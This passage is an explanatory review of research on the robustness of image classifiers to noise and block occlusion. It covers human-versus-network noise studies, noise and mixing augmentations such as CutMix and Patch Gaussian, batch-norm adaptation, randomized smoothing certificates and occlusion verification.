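In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of distortion and collected 82,880 human trials in a laboratory. Few people can name ImageNet's many dog breeds, so the researchers grouped some of its classes into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car, clock and bottle. In each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 200. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The short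 exposure and the noise pattern were meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, because the networks process a picture in a single forward pass. A network's answer was the category whose ImageNet classes had the highest total probability. Chance accuracy was 1/16, or 6.25%.

The researchers converted each picture to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%, which squeezed all pixel values into the range from 0.35 to 0.65. They then added uniform noise by drawing an independent random number between −w and w for each pixel. The width w was 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 or 0.9. Five people took part, with 1,280 trials each.

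People were clearly more accurate in noise than all three networks in the study (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet). An earlier version of the work, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), gives exact figures for people and three slightly older networks. The last two columns show the noise width at which each reached roughly the same accuracy.

| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at w = 0.1 | Width for about 46% | Width for about 17% |
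|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Two of the networks beat people on the noiseless pictures. At w = 0.1, people lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy and each network lost more than 45. People tolerated roughly three to six times as much noise for the same accuracy. The pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably trained on clean colour versions of them, which makes their losses more striking. All these networks are about a decade old or older, so the gap may not hold for current models.

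As the noise grew, people continued to spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, whereas each network concentrated its answers on one or two. Geirhos and colleagues report that ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture with strong noise "bottle". In the 2017 experiment, at w = 0.35, AlexNet labelled 92% of pictures "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 62.5% "dog". These biases did not match how common the categories were in the training data, and they changed with the type of distortion. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks may treat noise as part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

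### Training on one kind of noise

In the 2018 study, the researchers then tested whether training could close the gap. They trained copies of ResNet-50 from random starting weights on the 16 categories, using about a fifth of the ImageNet training pictures. They trained each copy on one type of distortion at all the strengths used in the test. One type was salt-and-pepper noise, which turns up to 95% of pixels, chosen at random, completely black or white.

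These specialised networks beat people by a large margin on the distortion they had trained on, so the ResNet-50 architecture can learn to recognise objects in heavy noise. Dodge and Karam had also trained networks on distorted pictures, but theirs did not reach human accuracy.

A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look similar to people. An ordinary network was also close to chance on both, so training on one noise brought almost no benefit on the other.

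Training on a wider variety of images did little to help networks handle unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight of nine image types, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks reached high accuracy on the eight types they had seen, but they scored between 11% and 14% on the missing noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

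One possible reason is the low contrast of the pictures. Their undamaged pixels all lie between 0.35 and 0.65, so any pure black or white pixel must be salt-and-pepper damage. A network could learn to ignore such pixels and rely on the rest, which are intact. This does not work for uniform noise, which changes every pixel. The study did not test this explanation.

### Training on Gaussian noise with a tuned σ

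In 2020 Rusak and colleagues reported much better transfer. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In each batch they left half of the images clean and added Gaussian noise to the other half, clipping the result to between 0 and 1. They tuned σ over nine values and also tried drawing it at random from a set for each image.

The best single σ for training was about 0.5, stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues argue that too small a σ leaves pictures too similar to clean ones, while too large a σ makes the network specialise in that particular noise.

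They also trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels and is not among the 15 test corruptions. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the five severities. The learned noise and AugMix are explained below.

| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 29 | 24 | 46 |
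| Speckle noise | 75.8 | 46.4 | 44.5 | 55 | 49 | 46 |
| Gaussian, σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 67 | 64 | 45 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 58 | 57 | 44 |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 65 | 64 | 44 |
| Learned noise, linked pixels | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 65 | 64 | 44 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 41 | 38 | 47 |

Training at σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on the 12 corruptions that are not noise by 4.8 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Accuracy rose on nine of the 12, most of all on frosted-glass blur (27% to 38%), pixelation (45% to 55%) and JPEG compression (53% to 62%). It did not change on brightness and contrast, and fell slightly on fog. The corruptions with the largest gains destroy fine detail, as noise does, whereas fog mainly changes brightness and contrast over large areas. *Revisiting Batch Normalization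 for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) notes earlier findings that training on Gaussian noise lowers robustness to fog and contrast changes.

Training on the benchmark's own five σ values gave higher accuracy on Gaussian noise (67% against 58%) but a smaller gain on the other corruptions. A researcher who tuned σ on Gaussian noise alone would therefore have picked the setting that generalises less well.

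The robustness gained by training on Gaussian noise carried over almost perfectly to uniform noise. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the median distance at which noise caused a mistake was about 39 for both kinds. Training on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 raised it to 74.8 for Gaussian and 74.9 for uniform noise, and training on the five σ values raised it to 130.1 and 130.7. This is probably because a network's filters add up many pixels, and such sums are close to normally distributed for either kind of noise.

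### Noise that a second network learns

Other noise distributions can do more damage than Gaussian noise of the same total size. Rusak and colleagues searched for the worst one by training a small second network, a noise generator, to make the classifier fail. The generator turns random numbers into noise, pixel by pixel. It does not take the image as input, so it learns a distribution of noise and cannot tailor the noise to a particular image. The median distance needed to cause a mistake fell from 39.0 with Gaussian noise to 15.7 with the learned noise.

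Training on Gaussian noise gave only limited protection against learned noise. The network trained on five σ values tolerated more than three times as much Gaussian noise as before, but its median distance for learned noise rose from 15.7 to just 24.0.

The researchers then alternated between training the classifier and training the generator. Half of each batch stayed clean, 30% received noise from the current generator, and 20% received noise from earlier versions so that the classifier would stay robust to older patterns. They also regularly restarted the generator from scratch. They fixed the noise size at 135, about the size of clipped Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. The resulting classifier had a median distance of 95.4 for learned noise and 136.7 for Gaussian noise. However, its accuracy on the 12 other corruptions was 47.7%, only 0.6 points higher than with simple Gaussian training.

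In a second version, the generator could correlate the noise within 3-by-3-pixel areas, which produced small blotches that look somewhat like snowflakes. Accuracy on snow was 39%, compared with 36% for the version with independent noise at each pixel.

Adversarial training carried over much less well. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, ten points below the ordinary network, and scored 5.8% on fog. Training on Gaussian noise did help against small adversarial changes, raising accuracy from 41.1% to 49.0% for changes of length 0.12. The flat-boundary formula predicts this, since a lower error rate in noise implies a more distant boundary.

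### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies agree that a network can learn to handle the noise it trains on. They disagree most clearly about salt-and-pepper noise, which ImageNet-C calls impulse noise. A 2018 study found that training on uniform noise left accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise close to chance, while a 2020 study found that training on Gaussian noise raised it from 24% to 57%. The type of training noise is unlikely to explain the different results, because a ResNet-50 responds almost identically to uniform and Gaussian noise of the same size.

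Noise strength is a better candidate explanation. Rusak and colleagues say that the earlier study used much larger noise, but its noise widths have to be converted to standard deviations before the two studies can be compared. Uniform noise between −w and w has a standard deviation of w/√3. Because the pictures were reduced to 30% of their contrast, dividing this standard deviation by 0.3 gives the σ with the same ratio of noise to picture at full contrast.

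| Width w | Standard deviation | Equivalent σ at full contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 1.73 |

By this measure, w = 0.2 matches the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, and the three larger widths exceed it. Clipping makes the last two values somewhat too high. Three eighths of the noise training for the 2018 networks therefore used a σ above 0.5, the value that worked best in 2020. The pictures were grey, so the noise was the same in all three colour channels and a network could not reduce it by averaging over them.

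A second difference is that half the training pictures in 2020 were clean, whereas the networks trained on a single noise type in 2018 saw no ordinary colour pictures. The two networks trained on eight picture types did see some, but they still scored at most 14% on the noise missing from their training, so a small share of clean pictures is evidently not enough.

The third difference is the starting point. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from random weights than when they continued from a trained network. Their comparison with Ford and colleagues, who trained an Inception v3 from scratch with noise on every picture, suggests that the starting point matters less for transfer to other corruptions. Averaged over the 12 corruptions that are not noise, the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' network rose from about 39% to 43%. Rusak and colleagues' own Inception v3, which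 they trained from a trained network at σ = 0.4 with half of the pictures clean, rose from about 42% to 47%. The gains are similar, so neither starting from random weights nor adding noise to every picture prevents transfer.

Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain, but the combination of very strong noise and low contrast seems the most likely explanation. Differences in testing may also exaggerate the disagreement. The 2018 comparison used one fairly hard level for each distortion, at which an ordinary network was already close to chance, so a small improvement could go unnoticed. ImageNet-C averages over five severities, so a gain at the mild ones would show up in the average.

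### Similarity between training and test corruptions

Even the 2020 results may be weaker evidence about unfamiliar corruptions than they seem. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that data augmentation helps mainly when it produces pictures that resemble the test corruption, which can happen even when training excludes the exact test corruptions. In one of their experiments, networks trained on shifted and overlaid copies of CIFAR-10 pictures did much better on motion blur, which they had not trained on. Overlaid shifted copies look like a blur. Training on colour changes did not help.

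To measure resemblance, they used the last hidden layer of a trained network, which describes each picture as a list of numbers, h(x). They describe an image change t by its average effect on that list:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

Their minimal sample distance is the distance from a corruption's average description to the nearest of many randomly drawn training changes:

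MSD = min over sampled training changes a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

where c runs over random versions of the corruption. They use the nearest example because a network may need only a few similar pictures. In one test they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

Mintun and colleagues built 512 training schemes from nine simple image changes and compared each scheme's distance with its error on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness an exception, so schemes with an example closer to the corruption tended to make fewer errors. They then built new benchmarks from corruptions that are far from the original 15 by this measure. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse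 on these benchmarks, though some still beat ordinary training.

This objection applies to AugMix, a method that blends several randomly altered copies of each training picture and had the best accuracy in the table on corruptions other than noise. AugMix excludes operations that overlap with the benchmark, but Rusak and colleagues point out that one remaining operation, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks much like JPEG compression. The objection applies less to noise training because glass blur and pixelation do not look like noise to people, although a network might still represent them in a similar way to noise.

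*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of noisy pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set. A ResNet-18 trained only on clean pictures scored about 25% when salt-and-pepper noise replaced 20% of the pixels. Adding that noise to 10% to 20% of the training pictures raised the score to about 91%, with little loss on clean pictures. This supports the finding that a few similar examples are enough, but the study tested each network only on clean pictures and on the noise it had trained with, so it doesn't show whether the robustness carries over to other noise.

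In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested transfer using noise added inside the network. They recorded how a corruption changed the signals in one layer of a small convolutional network and calculated the covariance of those changes, which describes how strongly each signal varies and which signals vary together. They then added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer and retrained the later layers on clean pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

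Training with noise modelled on motion blur raised accuracy on motion blur from 30% to 64%, while unstructured noise of the same strength left it at 29%. For most corruptions, training with noise modelled on a different corruption helped little or not at all. The benefit carried over best between Gaussian and impulse noise, so here too training on one kind of pixel noise helped with another. The evidence comes mostly from one small network, and the method requires examples of the corruption in advance.

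### What noise changes inside a network

Part of the damage from noise arises in the batch-normalisation layers, whose stored mean μ and standard deviation s no longer fit. Each layer rescales a signal z as

z′ = (z − μ)/s.

If a first-layer filter has weights wⱼ, then, ignoring clipping, Gaussian noise leaves its average output unchanged but adds σ²Σwⱼ² to the variance. The stored s is now too small, so the normalised signals spread too widely. Many networks then replace negative signals with zero, so the extra spread raises the average. A signal that is zero on the clean picture averages about 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation after this step. The next layer therefore receives signals with the wrong mean as well as the wrong spread.

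Recomputing μ and s from noisy pictures corrects both. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* combines the stored and new values when few pictures are available:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ(training) + n/(N + n) · μ(test),

and does the same for the variance. Here n is the number of test pictures and N sets how much weight the stored values keep. With N = 16 and n = 8, the test pictures contribute a third. A single picture contributes only 1/17, yet this lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4. With N = 0, which discards the stored values, the network needed about eight pictures just to match its original score.

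Without any correction, a ResNet-50 trained on learned noise that is correlated across pixels reached 50.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, almost the 50.7% that the ordinary network reaches with the full correction. Applying the correction to the noise-trained network raised its accuracy to 58.0%, so the benefits of the two methods overlap only in part. Noise training must do more than make a network tolerate shifted signals, or the correction would have added little.

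When Mintun and colleagues used altered pictures only to recompute the batch-normalisation values, without training on them, the pictures' similarity to the test corruption still predicted the error. So some of the benefit of training on similar pictures may come from the signal statistics they produce.

The correction does not help every model. It lowered mean corruption error from 66.6 to 56.7 for a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet. When the same architecture was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the error barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Very large training sets may be varied enough that the stored values also suit corrupted pictures.

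Rescaling also cannot restore information that later layers have lost. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) measured how well individual features, the signals a network computes from a picture, withstand corruption. Robust features became scarcer in deeper layers under both Gaussian noise and fog.

### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Training on noise is also used for classifiers that add noise to the pictures they classify. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a proof that a classifier's behaviour in Gaussian noise can guarantee its resistance to small adversarial changes. Their method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label.

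Suppose the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every picture within distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The proof uses the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the copies, that share falls fastest when the boundary is flat and the picture moves straight towards it. Even in this case, the share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) after a move of length r. This stays above one half as long as r is less than R, so no other label can win.

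For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.64. This is a guaranteed minimum distance from the picture to the smoothed classifier's boundary, whatever shape the original network's boundaries have. The flat-boundary formula gives the same number for a 10% error rate, but it only estimates the picture's distance from the original network's boundary.

In practice p must be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee needs a lower confidence bound on p. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. At σ = 0.5 this gives a radius of 1.23, the largest that 1,000 copies can certify at that confidence level.

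The method works only if the network recognises noisy pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels most pictures at σ = 0.38, so at σ = 0.5 the correct label would rarely have a share above one half. Training on noise raises that share. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p but tends to lower p, because it makes the pictures harder to recognise.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a picture with 150,528 colour values. It allows one value to change by 0.64, or every value to change by about 0.0017, which is less than half a grey level. A 56-pixel square occluding block that changes each colour value beneath it by 0.2 moves the picture a distance of about 19, thirty times the guaranteed radius. A classifier with this guarantee could therefore still fail when something covers a small part of the object.

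## Covering a growing square of the image: the CutMix test

Block occlusion has no standard benchmark like ImageNet-C. Researchers usually write their own code to cover the images, and they choose different shapes, positions and amounts. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) hides 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of each ImageNet image. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) pastes rotated objects onto the image until they hide about 10, 20 or 30% of it. Accuracies at 20% occlusion from these two papers therefore can't be compared.

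Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) used one of the simplest tests, which covers the image with a square that grows from the centre. Their paper, *CutMix*, introduced a training method of the same name, and the test compares it with ordinary training and two older methods, Cutout and Mixup.

### The growing square

Yun and colleagues tested four ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet validation images, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. They set every colour value inside a centred square to zero and measured the error rate as the side of the square grew from 0 to 224 pixels. In a second version, they kept the square and set everything outside it to zero.

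| Side of square | Hidden when the centre is blank | Hidden when the border is blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 56 | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| 112 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 158 | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 23.4% |
| 224 | 100% | 0% |

With a blank centre, error rises from its clean value to 99.9%. By then every picture is the same blank square, so the network gives them all the same label, which is correct for 50 of the 50,000 pictures. With a blank border, error starts at 99.9% and falls to its clean value. The clean error was 23.7% for the ordinary network, 22.9% with Cutout, 22.6% with Mixup and 21.4% with CutMix.

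Yun and colleagues plot the remaining curves and describe them in the text. In both versions of the test, Cutout and CutMix lowered the error considerably, and Mixup only slightly. CutMix did nearly as well as Cutout even though its training images had no blank regions.

### How the three methods alter training pictures

All three methods are forms of data augmentation. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017), by Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor, introduced Cutout, which replaces a randomly placed square in a training picture with a constant colour and keeps the label. As DeVries and Taylor enlarged the square, accuracy on uncovered pictures rose and then fell, eventually below that of ordinary training. The best side length was 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A 16-pixel square has a quarter of the area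 of a 32-pixel picture, but it hides only about 19% on average because part of the square can fall outside the picture. Yun and colleagues used a 112-pixel square on ImageNet, which is also a quarter of the picture's area.

Mixup blends two whole pictures, x₁ and x₂, and their labels, y₁ and y₂:

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂,

y′ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. CutMix mixes the labels in the same way but combines the pictures with a mask:

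x′ = (1 − m)x₁ + mx₂.

This formula describes block occlusion with a second photograph as the fill. The mask m equals 1 inside a random rectangle whose width and height are √(1 − λ) times those of the picture, so the rectangle covers a fraction 1 − λ of the picture's area. If part of the rectangle falls outside the picture, the code recalculates λ from the part inside.

Given a picture of a dog, a picture of a cat and λ = 0.75, Mixup overlays a faint cat on the whole image, while CutMix pastes a 112-pixel square of the cat picture somewhere on the dog picture. Both methods label the result 75% dog and 25% cat.

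### Why removing regions helps more than blending

If a network can label most dogs from the face alone, ordinary training does little to strengthen its response to the legs or the belly. When Cutout or CutMix covers the face, the network can reduce its training error only by using other parts of the dog. Mixup lowers the contrast of the face without removing it, so a network can continue to rely on the same few features.

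Yun and colleagues found support for this explanation in a localisation test. They calculated which regions of a picture contributed most to the network's label and drew a box around them. An answer counted as correct if the label was right and the box overlapped enough with the true box around the object. On a set of bird photographs, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 49.4% and Mixup scored 49.3%. Cutout raised the score to 52.8% and CutMix to 54.8%, as expected if these networks used more of the bird.

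*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) gives a mathematical argument for why both methods lead a network to learn more of a picture's features than ordinary training does. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy on complete pictures rose from 95.16% to 96.05% with Cutout and 96.29% with CutMix.

*MergeMix* (2025) gives exact accuracy figures for DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, on ImageNet under heavy occlusion. These figures cannot fill in the 2019 curves because the network is different and accuracy depends on the shape and position of the hidden area as well as its size.

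| Training | Nothing hidden | 50% hidden | 70% hidden | 80% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.5% | 67.9% | 60.4% | 51.7% | 34.1% |
| Mixup | 78.7% | 71.9% | 62.4% | 51.5% | 33.1% |
| CutMix | 80.2% | 72.9% | 64.6% | 56.0% | 39.7% |

All three networks lose about 7 points by the time half of the image is hidden, so up to that level the Mixup and CutMix networks lead mainly because they started higher. When 80% is hidden, Mixup no longer leads ordinary training, but CutMix still leads it by 4.3 points, and by 5.6 points at 90%.

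Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, found that training on partly covered pictures usually lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy on complete ones when each picture appeared once per batch, covered or uncovered. When they put both a covered and an uncovered copy of every picture in the same batch, accuracy rose from 76.40% to as much as 77.25%. The older, less accurate AlexNet gained almost nothing from the same procedure, and they conclude that only a sufficiently powerful architecture is likely to benefit on ImageNet. Yun and colleagues gained accuracy from Cutout without paired copies, but they trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 100.

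### The earlier Random Erasing test

Two years before CutMix, *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) tested networks on CIFAR-10 images covered by growing rectangles. Its training method replaces each pixel in a rectangle with a random value in about half of the training images. The rectangle covers 2% to 40% of the image, lies wholly inside it and can be up to about three times as long as it is wide.

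"Random Erasing Data Augmentation" tested the networks on pictures partly covered by rectangles of the same shapes, again filled with random values, and increased the covered area. On complete pictures, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 5.17% with ordinary training and 4.31% with Random Erasing. With half of the picture covered, the error rates rose to 75.04% and 56.36%. These correspond to accuracies of about 25% and 44%, compared with 10% for guessing.

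This test favours Random Erasing, because the fill and shapes match those used in training and the area is only slightly larger than the training maximum. Mintun and colleagues' argument about similar training and test corruptions applies here. CutMix's result on blank squares is better evidence of transfer, because the network had not seen that fill in training, although its training images contained straight-edged rectangles.

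Zhong and colleagues also found that the damage had to be in one piece. When they instead gave random values to about as many scattered pixels as a large rectangle covers, the error on complete pictures rose from 5.17% to 6.52%. Scattered random pixels spoil fine detail everywhere, whereas a rectangle hides one part of an object and leaves the rest sharp.

### How position and fill change the curve

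Photographers tend to place their subject in the middle and in full view, which Fong and Vedaldi call "photographer bias". A central square therefore usually covers part of the object even when the square is small. A 56-pixel square placed at random inside the picture covers the exact centre only 11% of the time, so accuracy averaged over random positions should fall more slowly as the square grows. For the same reason, blanking the border should do less harm than blanking the centre when both hide half of the picture.

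The colour of a zero-filled square is often unclear. Zeros inserted before normalisation make a black square, while zeros inserted afterwards make a square in the dataset's average colour, usually a brownish grey. Yun and colleagues say only that they used zeros in their test. Fong and Vedaldi state that they inserted theirs after normalisation.

Zhong and colleagues compared four ways of filling the covered area in training images, but they measured error only on complete images. Random values and the average colour gave nearly equal errors (4.31% and 4.35%), followed by black (4.62%) and white (4.85%). All four gave lower errors than ordinary training.

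The fill matters in testing because a block adds something to the image as well as hiding part of it. A black square has four sharp edges and a large uniform area, and a network might respond to these as if they belonged to an object. *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (2021) argues that such artefacts bias the usual measures of occlusion robustness, and Marcu (2022) makes the same objection in *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion*. A network trained on pasted rectangles may have learned to ignore their edges, which would improve its score without making it better at recognising partly hidden objects.

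However, *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) compares white, black, noise, texture and object fills and finds that the choice barely affects model rankings. The two findings are compatible if artefacts lower every model's accuracy about equally, or if they mainly distort comparisons between training methods. Rankings are then safer to report than absolute accuracies.

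In a June 2026 protocol, Preble and colleagues covered part of each Fashion-MNIST image with a black square at a random position. The square's side ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 of the image's height, so it hid between 0.64% and 64% of the area. At a side of 0.6, hiding 36% of the area, their small convolutional network classified 46% of the images correctly. Adding noise inside the network, with a covariance modelled on the effect of such squares, raised accuracy to 78%. Unstructured noise of the same strength gave 44%, no better than adding no noise.

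Position matters less as the square grows. If a square with sides 0.8 times the image's stays inside the picture, it covers the central 60% of the width and height wherever it lands, so placing it randomly is nearly the same as centering it. The black fill is also unusually mild here because Fashion-MNIST shows clothing on a black background, so the square changes nothing where it covers only background.

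### Proving that no position changes the label

An average over random block positions can miss the one that hides a decisive detail, but formal verification checks every position. Given a picture, a network and a block size, a verifier either proves that no combination of position and permitted fill changes the label, or finds a covered version of the picture that the network labels differently. The proof applies only to that picture, so it doesn't establish the network's accuracy on new ones.

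*OccRob* (2023) describes a verifier that represents the occlusion as a small neural network and passes the combined problem to Marabou, a program that searches for inputs violating a stated property. The evaluation used simple fully connected networks and 30 pictures from each of two datasets, a much smaller scale than the CutMix test, which used a ResNet-50 and 50,000 pictures.

The number of possible fills is part of the difficulty. If every pixel under a 5 × 5 block can independently take any of 256 grey values, there are 256²⁵, or about 10⁶⁰, fills for each position. A method might not need to try them all, but Goyal and Dutta proved in 2026 that the problem is NP-complete for binarised networks, whose internal units output only −1 or +1. A proposed solution is therefore quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the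 problem.

Their proof turns a famous hard problem into a question about occlusion. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Goyal and Dutta let each pixel under the block stand for one variable, with values above 127.5 meaning true and lower values meaning false. They then build a network that calculates the formula. With true as +1 and false as −1, a unit can compute "a or b or c" as

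sign(a + b + c + 2),

which is −1 only when all three inputs are −1. A similar unit computes "and". The network outputs −1 for the original picture and +1 for any fill that makes the formula true. Some fill therefore changes the label exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all such networks would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

The problem becomes much easier if the whole block has a single colour c. For a fixed position, the total input to unit k in the first layer is

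z = aₖc + bₖ,

where aₖ and bₖ depend on the weights and the uncovered pixels. As c increases, this sum changes sign at most once, at c = −bₖ/aₖ. With N units in the first layer there are at most N such points, which divide the colour scale into at most N + 1 intervals. Within an interval every first-layer output stays the same, so the label does too, and the verifier needs to try only one colour from each.

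A 5 × 5 block has 24 × 24 = 576 possible positions in a 28 × 28 picture. With 100 units in the first layer, a complete check takes at most 576 × 101 = 58,176 runs of the network. This shortcut depends on units with only two possible outputs. In an ordinary network, the signals keep changing within each interval, and deeper layers can add more points where the label changes.

### Whether noise and occlusion robustness conflict

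The training methods that help most with blocks differ from those that help most with noise. In *RandoMix*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with several methods, then tested each version on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class companion of CIFAR-10-C, and on images with randomly placed blocks of zeros.

| Training | Clean error | Corruption error | Occlusion error |
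|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.3% | 49.4% | 42.5% |
| Mixup | 17.5% | 41.7% | 43.4% |
| CutMix | 17.5% | 52.9% | 33.4% |
| ResizeMix | 17.1% | 50.4% | 27.3% |
| RandoMix | 15.2% | 42.2% | 27.7% |

Mixup and CutMix have the same clean error, but Mixup handles noise better and CutMix handles occlusion better. ResizeMix, which shrinks a whole picture and pastes it onto another, behaves like CutMix. A likely reason is that Mixup changes every pixel of a training picture, as noise does, while the cut-and-paste methods leave all visible pixels intact. A network trained on intact pixels can rely on fine detail, which noise destroys.

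The corruption error covers blur, weather and digital effects as well as noise, so it is only indirect evidence about Gaussian noise. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tested Gaussian noise directly in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*. They found that Cutout improved accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures but not robustness to Gaussian noise, whereas training on Gaussian noise improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

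RandoMix picks one of four mixing methods, including Mixup and CutMix, at random during training and almost matches the best single method on each test, so the conflict is avoidable. Some results may also depend on the dataset. Yun and colleagues found that CutMix raised ImageNet accuracy under a simple adversarial attack from 8.2% to 31.0%, but Liu and colleagues found no benefit from CutMix against the same kind of attack on CIFAR-100.

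Lopes and colleagues tried to combine noise training and Cutout in a single operation, Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise inside a randomly placed square and leaves the rest of the image clean. It becomes ordinary noise training when the square is very large, and approaches Cutout when the noise is so strong that almost nothing under the square remains recognisable. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the best squares were about 25 pixels wide, with σ up to 1.0.

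The table shows their results for a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Here mean corruption error is relative to the ordinary network, which scores 100.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cutout, 16-pixel square | 97.0% | 100.2 | 95.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.1% | 88.7 | 99.5 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 79.7 | 85.8 |

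Patch Gaussian had the lowest corruption error and kept half of Cutout's gain in clean accuracy. Lopes and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of clean and noisy regions, which makes the network less sensitive to fine-grained noise but still lets it learn from fine detail where the image is clean.

On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 75.3 to 71.4, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100, but clean accuracy also fell from 76.4% to 76.0%. For the deeper ResNet-200, mCE fell from 67.5 to 60.4 with no loss of clean accuracy. mCE measures errors under corruptions that leave the whole object in view, so these results do not establish that a network trained with noisy squares also classifies images with opaque squares more accurately.

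## Removing many small patches: transformers against convolutional networks

PatchDrop, a test from 2021, hides many small squares scattered across a picture instead of one growing square. It produced a very large gap between transformers and convolutional networks. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues attributed the gap to the way transformers process pictures. Later studies dispute how much of the gap the architecture explains.

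### The PatchDrop test

The test divides a 224-pixel-wide picture into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, and sets every colour value in some of the patches to zero. Naseer and colleagues call the share of blanked patches the "information loss". The name is imprecise because neighbouring patches often look alike, so half of the patches can carry well over half of the useful content.

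The study removed patches in three ways: at random, starting with the most salient (those with the most foreground information), or starting with the least salient. It ranked the patches using the attention of DINO, a transformer that was trained on unlabelled images and tends to pick out the main object. Percentages in the two salience tests refer to foreground information, not area, and a tenth of the pixels can hold half of that information.

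All three tests used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Naseer and colleagues averaged the random test over five runs with different masks. The salience masks are not random, so they needed only one run.

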